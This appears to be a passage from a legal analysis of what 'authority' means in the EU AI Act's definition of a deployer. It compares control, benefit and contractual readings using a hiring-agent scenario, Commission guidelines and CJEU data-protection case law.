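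Assuming responsibility could also mean accepting a duty, for instance by signing a contract or naming an employee to oversee the system. This reading is not circular, because an authority can check whether the company accepted the duty. But a company could then avoid being a deployer by refusing the duty. If the employer and the vendor each declined responsibility for how the ranking agent is used, 400 applications would pass through a high-risk system that had no deployer.

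An example in the February 2025 guidelines also counts against this meaning. An employer uses an AI system to infer its employees' emotions, which Article 5 bans except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission writes that the ban applies to deployers even if the provider's terms exclude this use. The employer is still a deployer because of what it did with the system, even though it never accepted responsibility for using it to infer emotions and its contract may have forbidden that use.

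The remaining reading is that a company has authority over a system's use if it in fact decided that the system should be deployed and how it should be used. A regulator can find out who made these decisions from purchase records, account settings, internal messages and the agent's configuration. This finding doesn't depend on the deployer's duties, which follow from it, so the definition can separate deployers from other companies.

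The Commission's more specific statements fit this meaning best. In July 2026 it tied authority to whoever "takes the decision" on purposes and use. It excluded a company that commissions an advertisement from an agency because the company was not "taking decisions and exercising control" over the agency's use of AI. Both statements describe what a company does. If the Commission had meant accepting a duty, its examples would probably mention what the parties had agreed.

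One plausible reason the Commission wrote "assuming responsibility over the decision" instead of "making the decision" is that companies decide through people. If a head of recruitment subscribes to the ranking agent without telling the board, the wording attributes her decision to the company, which therefore cannot deny having made it. The phrase also covers a company that takes over an arrangement somebody else began, such as an employer that buys a competitor and keeps using its hiring software.

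This reading removes the circularity, but it does not show how specific the decision has to be. The employer decides something whether it selects the ranking agent by name or only tells its hiring agent to use whatever tools it needs to produce a shortlist. The words "the decision to deploy the system" suggest a decision about one particular system. The later words, on purposes and how to use the system, seem easier to satisfy with a general decision, since the purpose is recruitment whichever ranking tool the agent finds. The Commission does not discuss a case in which software selected the system.

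### The weight of the guidelines and what is still missing

Neither definition binds a court, but both will probably matter before any court rules on the phrase. The Commission wrote its guidelines to help providers, deployers and the national authorities that enforce the Act. An authority deciding whether the employer is a deployer will probably start from the Commission's wording, and the employer would need good reasons to depart from it. If the case reached a court, the employer could still argue that the Commission had misread Article 3(4).

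Each set of guidelines also concerns only one article of the Act. The February 2025 guidelines cover the bans in Article 5, and the July 2026 guidelines cover the transparency duties in Article 50. Neither interprets Article 26, which contains the main duties of deployers of high-risk systems such as the ranking agent. But Article 3(4) defines the deployer for the whole Act, so it would be odd if "authority" had different meanings for deep fakes and recruitment. The core of the definition, which the Commission repeated almost word for word, should therefore apply to Article 26 too. The mention of outputs is less certain to apply there, because it is probably connected with labelling.

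The guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain ought to deal with the problem directly. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, an overview of the planned guidance, lists them among several sets still to come. It also lists joint guidelines with the European Data Protection Board on how the Act interacts with data protection law, which could show whether the resemblance to the GDPR's definition of a controller is deliberate. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reports the Commission as saying that its AI Office would develop multiple guidelines during 2026.

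The value-chain guidelines do not appear to have been published by early October 2026, so the Commission has not yet issued a statement on authority specifically for chains of AI systems. The closest substitute is paragraph 12 of the transparency guidelines, which briefly mentions decentralised workflows.

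## Authority as control over the use

On the control reading, a company has authority over the use of an AI system if it decides whether to use the system, for what purpose and how. The Italian lawyer Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, similarly interprets authority as "decision-making power over whether, when, and how to utilize the AI system". This includes setting the limits of use and the company's policies for it.

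The best argument for this reading is that the harm an AI system does depends heavily on how someone uses it. Fabiano gives the example of a facial recognition system that could be used to find missing children or to conduct mass surveillance. The technology may be identical in both cases. Since the customer has a say in how it is used and the developer may have none, it makes sense to give the customer the duties that concern use.

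But "control" is vague. A company may control when a system runs but not what data it receives, or it may see every log but be unable to change anything. Fabiano lists several kinds of decision but doesn't specify whether a company must be able to make all of them.

### Five powers over a system

Control over a system's use includes the power to start using it, set its purpose, choose its inputs and settings, monitor it, and stop it. In the hiring case, the employer and the vendor each have some version of all five powers.

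| Power | The employer | The vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Decides whether its applications go to the ranking agent | Decides whether to offer the ranking agent to customers |
| Set the purpose | Decides which vacancy to fill and what the scores are for | States the intended purpose in its documents |
| Choose inputs and settings | Selects the applications and any settings open to customers | Selects the model and the settings that customers cannot change |
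| Watch | Can record what its own agent sends and receives | Can record how the ranking agent processes each request |
| Stop | Can disconnect its own agent | Can shut down the ranking agent for everyone |

A company has authority over the use of an AI system only if it can decide both whether to use the system and for what purpose. If it cannot decide whether to use the system, it is only carrying out somebody else's decision. If a hosting company switches on a client's AI system every morning but has no say in what the client uses it for, the client has the authority.

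A deployer does not need unlimited power to set a system's purpose. Under Article 26(1), the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use, so the employer can only choose among the uses that the vendor allows. A company that goes further may take on a provider's duties. Article 25(1)(c), reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, covers a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer could fall under this rule if it set up its hiring agent to use a general writing assistant to rank candidates. The rule would be unnecessary if deployers had no practical power over what a system is for.

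Someone who can start the use of an AI system can usually also stop it, but the power to stop it does not by itself amount to authority over the use. The vendor and the company that supplies its data centre with electricity can both shut down the ranking agent, but neither can decide that the employer will use it.

A company needs less power over inputs and settings. If it had none, it could hardly be deciding how to use the system, but choosing which applications to send already counts as deciding that. The ability to monitor the system is evidence of authority but can't be a requirement, because an employer could then escape a deployer's duties by setting up its agent to keep no records.

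### What Article 26 assumes about control

Article 3(4) does not mention these powers, so any view on which of them authority requires is an inference. The best support for such an inference comes from Article 26, where two duties depend on what the deployer controls. In the consolidated text that Eduverse reproduces, Article 26(4) requires input data to be relevant and sufficiently representative "to the extent the deployer exercises control over the input data". Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep a system's automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control".

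Both provisions apply to a company that is already a deployer and limit its duties to the input data or logs it controls. If a company had to control the input data to be a deployer, the limit in Article 26(4) would be pointless. The same is true of the logs. A company can therefore be a deployer without controlling either.

Article 16(e) has a matching rule for providers, who must keep the logs "when under their control". The legislature evidently expected the provider to hold the logs in some cases and the deployer in others, presumably depending on where the system runs. In the hiring case, the vendor probably holds most of the ranking agent's logs because the agent runs on its servers. This affects which company must keep the logs, but not which company is the deployer.

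Someone who thinks that authority requires more control could reply that "to the extent" suggests at least some control. For example, an employer may send CVs to a system that adds information from the candidates' public profiles. The employer then controls part of the input data, and Article 26(4) makes it responsible for that part. On this view, the provision does not show that a company can be a deployer if it controls no input data at all. The reply has some force, because the wording proves only that a deployer does not need complete control. But an extent can also be zero, and customers of online systems presumably often have no access to the logs.

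A better reply is that the other main duties in Article 26 have no such limit. Every deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's operation and assign people to oversee it. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and "suspend the use of that system". A company that could do none of this would be in breach from the first day, so the legislature must have assumed that every deployer has some control.

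This reply is convincing, but it requires the employer to control only its own use of the system, not how the system works. The employer can suspend its use of the ranking agent even if it cannot switch the agent off for other customers. It can also monitor the agent by comparing scores with applications, without seeing any code.

Article 26(2) requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". For a recruiter overseeing the ranking agent, authority must mean the power to act on what she sees, such as by disregarding a score or stopping the calls. She can only get this power from her employer, so the employer must have it too. The word may mean something slightly different in the definition of a deployer, but the two meanings are very likely related.

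Article 27 also fits the control reading. It requires some deployers, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy a high-risk system. They must describe the processes in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, and how people will oversee it. They must also take the provider's information into account when they assess the risks. The assessment therefore relies on the deployer for knowledge of its own plans and on the provider for knowledge of the system.

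### Controllers in data protection law

Data protection law raises a similar question about the "controller", who bears most of the duties under the GDPR. A controller determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, "alone or jointly with others". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has had to decide whether a company can be a controller when the processing happens automatically and on another company's computers.

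The closest case to an automated call between agents is *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* (CJEU, 2019, case C-40/17). The court decided it under the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the definition of a controller was essentially the same.

Fashion ID, an online clothing retailer, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website by adding a link to content on Facebook's server. When a visitor opened the website, the visitor's browser requested the button from Facebook and sent it the visitor's IP address and technical data about the browser. This happened even if the visitor had no Facebook account, never clicked the button and did not know the data was being sent. Fashion ID could not control what data the browser sent or what Facebook did with it. A consumer association sued for an injunction, and a German court asked the CJEU whether Fashion ID could be the controller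 of an operation it could not influence.

The CJEU said that the directive's aim, a high level of protection for people's rights, called for a broad definition of "controller". It then considered the collection and transmission of the data separately from whatever Facebook did later, because a company can be a joint controller only for the processing operations whose purposes and means it helps to determine.

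Fashion ID had helped to determine the means of collection and transmission by embedding the button, knowing that it would collect visitors' data and send it to Facebook. Facebook would not have received the data without the button, so Fashion ID had "a decisive influence" over the transmission. Fashion ID had also helped to determine the purposes of collection and transmission, because it wanted more publicity for its goods, while Facebook wanted the data for its own business. It did not matter that Fashion ID never had access to the data.

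The CJEU therefore considered Fashion ID and Facebook Ireland jointly responsible for the collection and transmission, although it left the final findings of fact to the German court. Fashion ID was not responsible for Facebook's later processing, because it did not determine the purposes or means of that processing. Since opening its website triggered the transmission, Fashion ID had to inform visitors and obtain any necessary consent, but only for the collection and transmission.

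Fashion ID's decision to embed the button was enough to make it responsible for every transmission, even though nobody at the company chose or watched them individually. By analogy, an employer that connects its hiring agent to the ranking agent has a decisive influence over each of the 400 calls, because none of them would happen without the connection. The analogy is weaker if the hiring agent found the ranking agent itself, because the CJEU relied on Fashion ID knowing what the button did.

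Using the second half of the judgment, the employer could accept responsibility for sending the applications but compare the ranking, which happens afterwards on the vendor's servers, to Facebook's later processing. The comparison is poor because the ranking agent scores the applicants at the request of the employer's agent and for the employer's vacancy. Using the CVs later to train a new product for the vendor would be much more like what Facebook did with the data.

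An earlier judgment further weakens the employer's argument. The CJEU's *Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz Schleswig-Holstein v Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein GmbH* (2018), case C-210/16, concerned an education company with a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and used the data to compile statistics, which it gave the company only in anonymised form. The CJEU still held that the company was a joint controller, because it could use filters to define which statistics Facebook compiled and whose data went into them. The court added that merely using a social network does not make somebody a controller, but that a company cannot avoid its duties by relying on another company's platform. An employer whose agent sends selection criteria to the ranking agent is in much the same position as the education company, because its criteria determine what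 another company's software does with people's data.

The regulators' guidance also allows a controller to leave technical matters to others. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020), summarizing draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), explains that the controller must decide the "essential means" of processing, including whose data to process, for how long, and who may have access. A processor (a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf) may decide practical matters such as the type of hardware or software. The EDPB issued the final version, *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), after a public consultation.

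### Where the comparison fails

Data protection law treats the choice of software as a practical detail that a controller can leave to somebody else, but the choice is central under the AI Act, because a company is the deployer of a particular AI system. An employer that orders a shortlist from a recruitment firm may be a controller of the applicants' data but have no authority over the ranking software the firm selects. Being a controller therefore does not make a company a deployer, even when both laws apply to the same applications.

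The definitions also use different words. A controller "determines the purposes and means" of processing, while a deployer is "using an AI system under its authority". The legislature did not adapt the older formula for the AI Act, which is some reason to expect a different test. A controller need not process any data itself. Fashion ID only caused visitors' browsers to send data to Facebook, which was enough to make it a controller. But a company that causes somebody else to use an AI system may not be using the system itself.

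The AI Act has no joint-deployer clause. The definition of a controller in EU data protection law includes the words "alone or jointly with others", and the CJEU relied on them when it held that several companies can be responsible for the same processing. Article 3(4) of the AI Act has no such words. A court could still find that two companies each use a system under their own authority, but it could not do so by copying the reasoning in Fashion ID.

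The CJEU limited Fashion ID's responsibility to collection and transmission, an approach that would also be difficult to copy under the AI Act. Data protection law divides processing into operations, and a company can be the controller of some and not others. The AI Act attaches deployer status to the use of a system. Article 26(4) and (6) limit two duties to what the deployer controls, but they don't make the employer a deployer of only part of the ranking agent.

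The AI Act and the GDPR also differ in purpose. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, a comparison published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the AI Act as product safety regulation with a concern for individual rights. The GDPR enshrines fundamental rights directly. The CJEU's broad definition of a controller depended on the aim of protecting people, which the AI Act shares. But the AI Act also gives the provider extensive duties before anyone uses a system. A broad definition of "deployer" is therefore less urgent, because people would still have some protection under a narrow one.

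The judgments remain useful on a narrower point, because in them the CJEU rejected the argument that a company has no influence over an automated operation merely because it cannot see or control the data involved. A court that accepted the same argument under the AI Act would have to explain why. The joint guidelines planned by the European Commission and the EDPB may help, and IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that the final version could be ready by the end of the year.

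### The employer and the ranking agent

On the control reading, the employer has authority over its use of the ranking agent, at least if one of its employees connected the two agents. The employer decided to rank its applicants with this system and set the goal, a shortlist of 12 for a particular vacancy. Its own agent selects which applications to send and acts on the scores. The employer can also disconnect the ranking agent at any time.

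The employer still decides how it recruits, even though it cannot see how the ranking agent works. It may not know how much weight the agent gives to a degree or a gap in employment, or when the vendor last replaced the underlying model, so it has good reason to ask the vendor for information and to test the scores before relying on them.

The power to disconnect an AI system is a weak sign of authority over it, because nearly every customer can end a contract. An employer that dismisses its recruitment firm also stops the firm's software from ranking its applicants, but it never had authority over that software. A better sign is that the employer can stop using the ranking agent and keep the rest of the process. In the hiring case, the employer can do this by removing one tool from its agent's list, whereas the recruitment firm's client can only ask the firm to rank the candidates some other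 way.

This sign is less useful if a vendor sells the hiring agent with the ranking agent built in, because the employer then has to keep both or give up both. The employer would probably still have authority over its use of the ranking agent if it bought the package to rank applicants and sets the criteria itself. The case for its authority would be weaker if the vendor set the criteria and the cut-off score and refused to change them. The employer would still have decided to use the system for recruitment, but it would have much less influence over how the system ranks its applicants.

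### Why authority cannot require technical control

A stricter version of the control reading would require technical control, meaning the ability to inspect or change how a system works. Most buyers of AI lack this ability. Even customers that install a system on their own servers often cannot readily understand or alter it.

Fabiano's examples of typical deployers are banks that use AI for credit decisions, hospitals that use it for diagnosis and employers that use recruitment algorithms. If authority required technical control, these organisations would be deployers only if they had built their systems or had unusual access to them. The Act's text suggests that the legislature expected ordinary buyers to be deployers. Article 26(7) imposes a duty on "deployers who are employers", and other paragraphs of the article set special rules for deployers that are financial institutions, law enforcement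 authorities or public bodies. Few of these organisations develop their own AI. The European Commission also accepts that authority does not always require technical control.

Companies with technical control over an AI system are often already its providers because they built it. Article 25(1)(b) also treats a deployer as a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. If being a deployer required technical control, few deployers would not also be providers, and the Act would hardly need a separate deployer role.

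If the vendor were the ranking agent's only deployer because it alone had technical control, the duties would also fall on the wrong company. Article 26(11) requires the deployer to tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions about them, or to help make them. The vendor would have to inform applicants it has no contact with, and assign people to oversee the ranking agent's use in every customer's hiring. The employer, which has the applicants' addresses and makes the hiring decision, would have neither duty.

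Without a requirement of technical control, the control reading could become too broad. If it were enough for a company to set a general goal and be able to switch off its own agent, the company would have authority over every AI system the agent called. The company's decision must therefore have some connection to the particular system. An employee who connects the ranking agent to the hiring agent provides that connection, but it is much less clear that one exists if the hiring agent itself selected the ranking agent.

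## Authority as benefit from the use

On the benefit reading, a company has authority over the use of an AI system if it gains from that use. If the employer's hiring agent found the ranking agent by itself, it is doubtful that the employer controls the ranking agent. But the employer still gains from using it, because it gets a shortlist of 12 without paying anyone to read 400 applications. The employer would therefore be the deployer, regardless of how its agent came to call the ranking agent.

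### Why gain might bring responsibility

The idea that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its costs predates AI and is one basis of strict liability, under which a person must pay for harm even without being at fault. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts convened by the European Commission, identifies benefit and control as central to many strict liability rules. The liable person exposed others to a risk that he or she controlled and gained from. The experts justify this as fair to the victim and as an incentive to reduce risk. A company that keeps the profits of a risky activity while others bear the losses has little reason to make it safer.

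The experts use cars to show how automation can shift much of the control from a product's owner to its producer while the owner benefits as before. The owner of an ordinary car gains from driving it and decides when, where and how to use and maintain it. The owner of a self-driving car still gains from it and chooses the destination, but the producer's software determines the route and speed, and the producer takes care of maintenance.

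The benefit reading appeals to people who fear that companies will use automation to avoid responsibility. A company can hand decisions to software until no employee has decided anything specific, and still keep the savings. If authority depended only on decisions, companies would have a reason to work this way, which a test based on benefit removes.

The experts had a similar concern about a hospital whose surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction. They consider it inconsistent to leave the patient without compensation when the hospital would have been liable for a human surgeon's comparable misconduct. They conclude that an operator should be liable for autonomous technology as it would be for the human helpers whose work the technology does. By the same reasoning, an employer should not have fewer duties because an agent has replaced its recruiter. But this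 principle does not depend on profit, since it would also apply to a hospital that treats patients for free.

### Control and benefit in earlier EU texts

In the texts that best support the benefit reading, benefit alone is never enough. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies defines an "operator" as the person who controls the risk connected with a technology's operation and benefits from that operation. It distinguishes a frontend operator, who primarily decides on and benefits from the technology's use, from a backend operator, who continuously defines its features and provides essential support. If there are both, the group would hold strictly liable whichever has more control over the risk.

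They considered using benefit to choose between the two, but found it too hard to quantify. The backend operator also gains, either from the data the technology generates or from fees that depend on how much customers use it. The same problem would arise in the hiring case if the vendor charged for each score. Both companies would gain from all 400 calls, and there is no obvious way to compare the employer's saved working hours with the vendor's fees.

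The European Parliament's resolution of 20 October 2020, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, adopted much of this scheme. It defines the frontend operator as a person who exercises "a degree of control over a risk" connected with the system's operation and functioning, and who "benefits from its operation". Its definition of the backend operator also requires a degree of control but does not mention benefit. Parliament justified holding operators liable on the ground that they control a risk, as a car owner does. It wanted multiple operators to share liability according to their degrees of control.

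Parliament also addressed the fear that companies would blame their software. Under its proposed rules, the operator of a high-risk system could not escape liability by arguing that an autonomous activity of the system had caused the harm. The rules defined "control" broadly, to include any action that influenced the system's operation and thus the risk to others, such as determining the input. An employer whose agent selects the applications would probably have had control in this sense. Parliament's proposal therefore addressed the fear without making everyone who benefited from a system an operator.

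Two texts from 2020 defined "deployer" itself in similar terms. The first draft of the liability resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020), defined the deployer as the person who decides on the use of the system, controls the risk, and benefits from its operation. Parliament changed the word to "operator" before adopting the text. A committee report on AI ethics, put to a vote in Parliament that October (European Parliament, 2020), defined a deployer as someone with "a controlling or managing function" who takes decisions, exercises control over the risk, and benefits from the deployment.

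| Text | Party it defines | Decisions | Control over a risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 expert report | Operator | Only for the frontend operator | Yes | Yes |
| May 2020 liability draft | Deployer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| October 2020 liability resolution | Frontend operator | No | Yes | Yes |
| October 2020 liability resolution | Backend operator | No | Yes | No |
| October 2020 ethics report | Deployer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
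| AI Act, Article 3(4) | Deployer | No | No | No |

Where these definitions mention benefit, it is an additional condition that narrows the group of responsible people, because someone who controls a risk without benefiting from it falls outside the definition. The benefit reading of Article 3(4) would instead widen the group by making companies deployers because they benefit. The closest support for this reading is a recital in the ethics report, which refers to deployers exercising control over the risks "or benefiting" from the deployment. Even there, the deployer must also take decisions about the deployment and have a controlling or managing function.

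### What follows from the missing word

Article 3(4) does not mention benefit, and there is some reason to think this omission matters. Parliament had adopted the ethics resolution, and the AI Act cites it in a footnote (reproduced in *Recital (5)*, part of an unofficial online copy of the Act), so the legislature knew of it. When Parliament renamed the "user" a "deployer" in 2023, it could have added the ethics report's requirement of benefit, but the definition still referred only to use under a company's authority.

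This argument is weaker than it seems because Article 3(4) also omits decisions and control over a risk. If omitting a criterion excluded it, the control reading would fail too. Parliament may only have wanted a better name for the party that the Commission had already defined. The liability resolution's definitions were also not an earlier version of Article 3(4). They distinguished the "user", who utilises a system, from the operator, and did not make every user an operator.

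The texts also had different functions. In the liability resolution, Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on compensation, mainly to settle who should pay after an AI system had harmed someone. A person who benefits from an activity can often pay for the harm out of the proceeds or buy insurance, even if they have little influence over how the activity is carried out. The AI Act, however, requires a deployer to oversee the system, monitor it and suspend its use if necessary. Benefiting from a system does not enable anyone to do these things, so it may be a poor reason to treat someone as a deployer, even if it is a good reason to make them pay compensation.

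We can safely infer that benefit is not a separate condition of being a deployer, so a company cannot escape a deployer's duties by showing that it lost money on the system. The omission doesn't settle whether benefit could help to explain "authority", but the ordinary meaning of the word counts against that reading. When a trustee manages a child's inheritance, the child benefits from the money, but the trustee has authority over it.

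The German and Dutch versions of Article 3(4) fit the benefit reading a little better because they refer to responsibility, and people often hold those who profit from something responsible for it. But both versions describe use on a company's own responsibility, which more naturally refers to how the company acts than to what it earns.

### The advertising client

The European Commission came close to rejecting the benefit reading in paragraph 14 of its July 2026 transparency guidelines. It gave the example of a company that orders an advertisement and leaves any use of AI to the agency, and said that this company is not a deployer.

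The company may gain more from the AI system than anyone else. The advertisement promotes its products, and the agency may have charged less because it used AI. The Commission does not mention any of this. It excludes the company because the company makes no decisions and has no control.

In another example from the same paragraph, a company outside the Union is a deployer because it uses an AI system to generate a deep fake of a celebrity for an advertisement that people see in the Union. Both companies gain from advertising made with AI, but only this one uses the AI system. The amount each earns from its campaign doesn't affect whether it is a deployer.

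The example would no longer cover the advertising client if it told the agency to generate every image with a particular AI tool, because the client would then be deciding whether and how to use AI. The case is less clear if the client only says that it has no objection to AI, but it probably remains outside the definition because the agency still decides whether to use AI, which tool to use and what to do with it. The wording also leaves open whether a client is a deployer if it gives detailed instructions but cannot make the agency follow them. In each case, the answer depends on what the client decided or controlled.

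A supporter of the benefit reading could reply that nobody loses protection in the Commission's example, because the agency is still a deployer and must label any deep fake. In the hiring case, by contrast, excluding the employer might leave the rejected applicants without any deployer, so benefit could serve as a fallback when nobody has control. The Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights makes this argument appealing, but Article 3(4) contains no fallback. With a fallback, the employer's status would also depend on whether the vendor had enough control to be a deployer, which the employer may be unable to find out.

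### A car dealer and a benefits office

The benefit reading counts too many companies as deployers when companies with no say in how an AI system is used also benefit from it. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess people who apply for loans, a high-risk use under Annex III. A car dealer sells more cars because the bank now approves loans within minutes. The dealer did not choose the system, cannot change it and may not know that it exists. If benefiting from the system gave the dealer authority over its use, the dealer could count as a deployer alongside the bank and would then need to assign someone to oversee the system.

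The result is even stranger for a self-employed plumber who borrows money for a van. He benefits from the system because it approves his loan, and the exception for personal use does not cover him because the van is for his business. He could therefore become a deployer of the system that assessed him, and would then have to inform himself that it had been used to assess him.

A supporter of the benefit reading could answer that the dealer and the plumber are not "using" the system, so they fall outside Article 3(4) whatever "authority" means. This avoids the absurd result, but it relies on the word "using" to exclude everyone whom the benefit reading wrongly includes. A recruiter who receives a bonus for every successful hire would still count as a deployer under that reading, because she uses the ranking program and gains from it, yet the Commission does not regard employees as separate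 deployers.

Counting only direct gains would not solve the problem either, because the bank pays the dealer directly for each car and the recruiter's bonus depends directly on the hires. Assigning authority to whoever gains most would require the calculation that the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered too uncertain.

In other cases the benefit reading covers too few parties. Suppose a public benefits office uses an AI system to check who is entitled to help with heating costs. The office selects the system, sets the criteria and acts on the results. The households receive the money, while the office pays for the software and earns nothing. On a strict benefit reading, the office has no authority over the system. The households are the only candidates, but they are not deployers because their use, if they use the system at all, is personal.

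A body can have authority over a system without profiting from it. Otherwise, it would make little sense for Article 3(4) to expressly include public authorities in the definition of a deployer, or for Article 27 to require public bodies to assess the effects of certain high-risk systems before deploying them.

The reading could still work if "benefit" included achieving one's aims. The office wants eligible households to receive support, so it would benefit when they do. But we would then have to determine whose purpose the system serves and who set that purpose, as we do under the control reading, so the two readings would be hard to distinguish.

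A test based on actual benefit also has a timing problem. An employer may discover after a year that the ranking agent recommended unsuitable candidates and cost more than it saved. The test would then imply that the employer had never been a deployer, which would be odd because its duties applied from the first day. A test based on expected benefit avoids this problem, but what a company expects to gain from a system is again close to its purpose in using it.

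### Gain as evidence of purpose

Benefit can still help to show whose purposes a system served. The CJEU's remarks on economic advantage in the Fashion ID case had a similar role, since the retailer's wish for more publicity helped to show why it had embedded the button. A regulator investigating automated calls could ask who paid for them, who received the results and whether they were useful to anyone else. Such evidence is particularly useful when there is no written decision to use the system.

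In the hiring case, the scores compare applicants for one of the employer's vacancies. They are of little use to anyone else, and the employer's agent uses them to choose 12 people. This is good evidence that the ranking served the employer's purpose. The vendor also benefits, but it earns its fee for supplying the ranking agent, and the fee would be the same whichever candidate got the job. If the vendor also sold information about the applicants to other employers, that income would suggest that it was pursuing a purpose of its own.

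Benefit is weaker evidence of authority when it is a side effect. The car dealer's higher sales show that fast loans help its business, but they don't show who decided to use AI to assess borrowers. Even in the hiring case, the employer's benefit shows what the scores were for, but not that anyone at the company chose to get them from this ranking agent.

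## Authority as a contractual position

If the employer signed a contract for the ranking agent, somebody at the company probably chose it, and the contract is better evidence of that choice than the savings are. On the contractual reading, the contract is also the source of the company's authority over the agent's use.

An agreement can place an AI system under a company's authority in two ways. It may give the company the right to use the system, in which case the deployer is the company that holds the licence, the account or the access key (the digital key sent with each call). Or it may name one of the parties as responsible, in which case that party is the deployer. If an employer opens an account on terms that make the vendor "responsible for all deployer obligations", the employer would be the deployer under the first approach because it holds the account, but the vendor would be the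 deployer under the second because the terms name it.

### The case for relying on the contract

The main attraction of treating authority as a contractual position is certainty. Under the control reading, an employer may have to work out which of its departments decided what, and when. If authority depended on the contract, the employer could look up the answer before its hiring agent first called the other AI system.

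Contracts also leave evidence, which is useful when software makes the calls and no employee remembers them. The access key links each of the 400 calls to a customer account, and the vendor's billing records show who opened the account and when.

A regulator can use the same records to find the employer. If a rejected applicant complains about the ranking agent, the regulator can ask the vendor for its customer list. Otherwise it might have to search for every company whose software has ever called the agent.

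Some of a deployer's duties, such as following the provider's instructions and reporting serious incidents to it, are also easier to perform under a contract. But Article 26(5) includes a rule for a deployer that is "not able to reach the provider", so the legislature did not assume that the two companies would always deal with each other.

These are good reasons for a regulator to ask for the contract first. They don't show that the contract should decide who the deployer is, because the company named in it may have no influence over how anyone uses the system.

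### Where the Act mentions contracts

Article 3(4) does not mention contracts, but Article 25, which Eduverse reproduces, mentions them twice. Under Article 25(1)(a), a company that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in service becomes the system's provider, "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated".

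Suppose a staffing company sells the vendor's ranking agent under its own brand. It is unclear how much the two companies can change by contract. They may be able to agree that the vendor keeps the provider's duties, even towards the authorities. Or the staffing company may be the provider whatever they agree, and the contract only determines which of them does the work. The word "obligations" slightly favours the second interpretation, because the exception doesn't mention who counts as the provider. But companies can already divide work between themselves, so the exception would add little if it only confirmed that.

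Neither interpretation gives much support to the contractual reading of Article 3(4). The exception for contracts covers a provider's duties in the case of rebranding. The legislature did not repeat it for the other ways of becoming a provider under Article 25(1), or for the deployer's duties in Article 26. Since the legislature allowed for contracts in that one case, it probably did not intend companies to reassign the deployer's role by agreement.

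The definition of a deployer does not mention contracts, but this proves little by itself. The definition of a provider in Article 3(3) does not mention them either, yet Article 25(1)(a) gives them some effect on a provider's duties. The lack of a similar exception for deployers anywhere in the Act is more persuasive.

Treating the two roles differently also makes sense. The vendor that built a ranking agent can still test and document it under a new brand name, because the software is the same. A deployer's duties, however, concern a particular use, so the vendor can't take over the employer's duty to suspend its use of the agent unless the employer also lets the vendor interrupt its recruitment.

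Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process "used or integrated" in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that make tools and components public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements.

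This duty could apply in the hiring case. If the employer built the hiring agent itself, it is probably the provider of a high-risk system that uses the ranking agent, so it would need a written agreement with the vendor. If the employer bought the hiring agent, that agent's provider would need the agreement, and the employer might not be a party to it.

The agreement under Article 25(4) does not make a company a provider or a deployer. A company must enter into it because it is already a provider, and the agreement does not have to identify the deployer. Article 26 does not require deployers to have a written agreement with the provider.

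An organisation can be a deployer without a contract with anyone. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines describe a public authority that develops its own scoring system and "deploys it" to predict fraud among people who receive household allowances. Such a body has no vendor, licence or customer account for the system. If authority had to come from an agreement, the system would have no deployer, even though the body that built it decides how to use it.

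A contract is therefore not a condition of being a deployer, but it can still be evidence of who decided to use a system and how to use it.

### When the terms do not match the facts

The European Commission's example of the employer that infers its workers' emotions in breach of the provider's terms also counts against the contractual reading. If authority depended on a contractual right to use the system, the employer could argue that a use forbidden by the contract was not under its authority, and so escape the ban by breaking the contract. The terms may still allow the provider to close the account or claim damages, but that is a matter between the two companies.

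The example is limited because the Commission assumes that the employer is the deployer and asks only whether the ban applies to it. It also concerns a banned practice, for which the Commission interprets "use" especially broadly. But in the same guidelines, the Commission ties the responsibilities of providers and deployers to their roles and their control over a system's design, development and actual use. It adds that authorities should consider who is "best placed to adopt specific preventive and mitigating measures". Neither statement makes the parties' contract the test. If the vendor's terms prohibited automated access and the employer's hiring agent called the ranking agent anyway, the employer could still be the deployer.

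Data protection regulators have dealt with contractual labels more directly. The GDPR requires a contract between a controller and a processor, so the parties often state in writing which is which. But the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020* say that the roles depend on each party's "actual activities in a specific situation" and that their allocation "as such is not negotiable". A company that decides why and how to process personal data is a controller even if its contract calls it a processor.

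The EDPB gives the contract some weight. An authority may rely on a contract's statement of who the controller is if it has no reason to doubt that the statement matches reality. If the parties never named a controller, their other terms may still show who makes the decisions. But if the contract were always decisive, companies could "allocate responsibility as they see fit". The EDPB also cites Advocate General Mengozzi, who warned in a CJEU case about Jehovah's Witnesses that too much formalism would make data protection law easy to circumvent.

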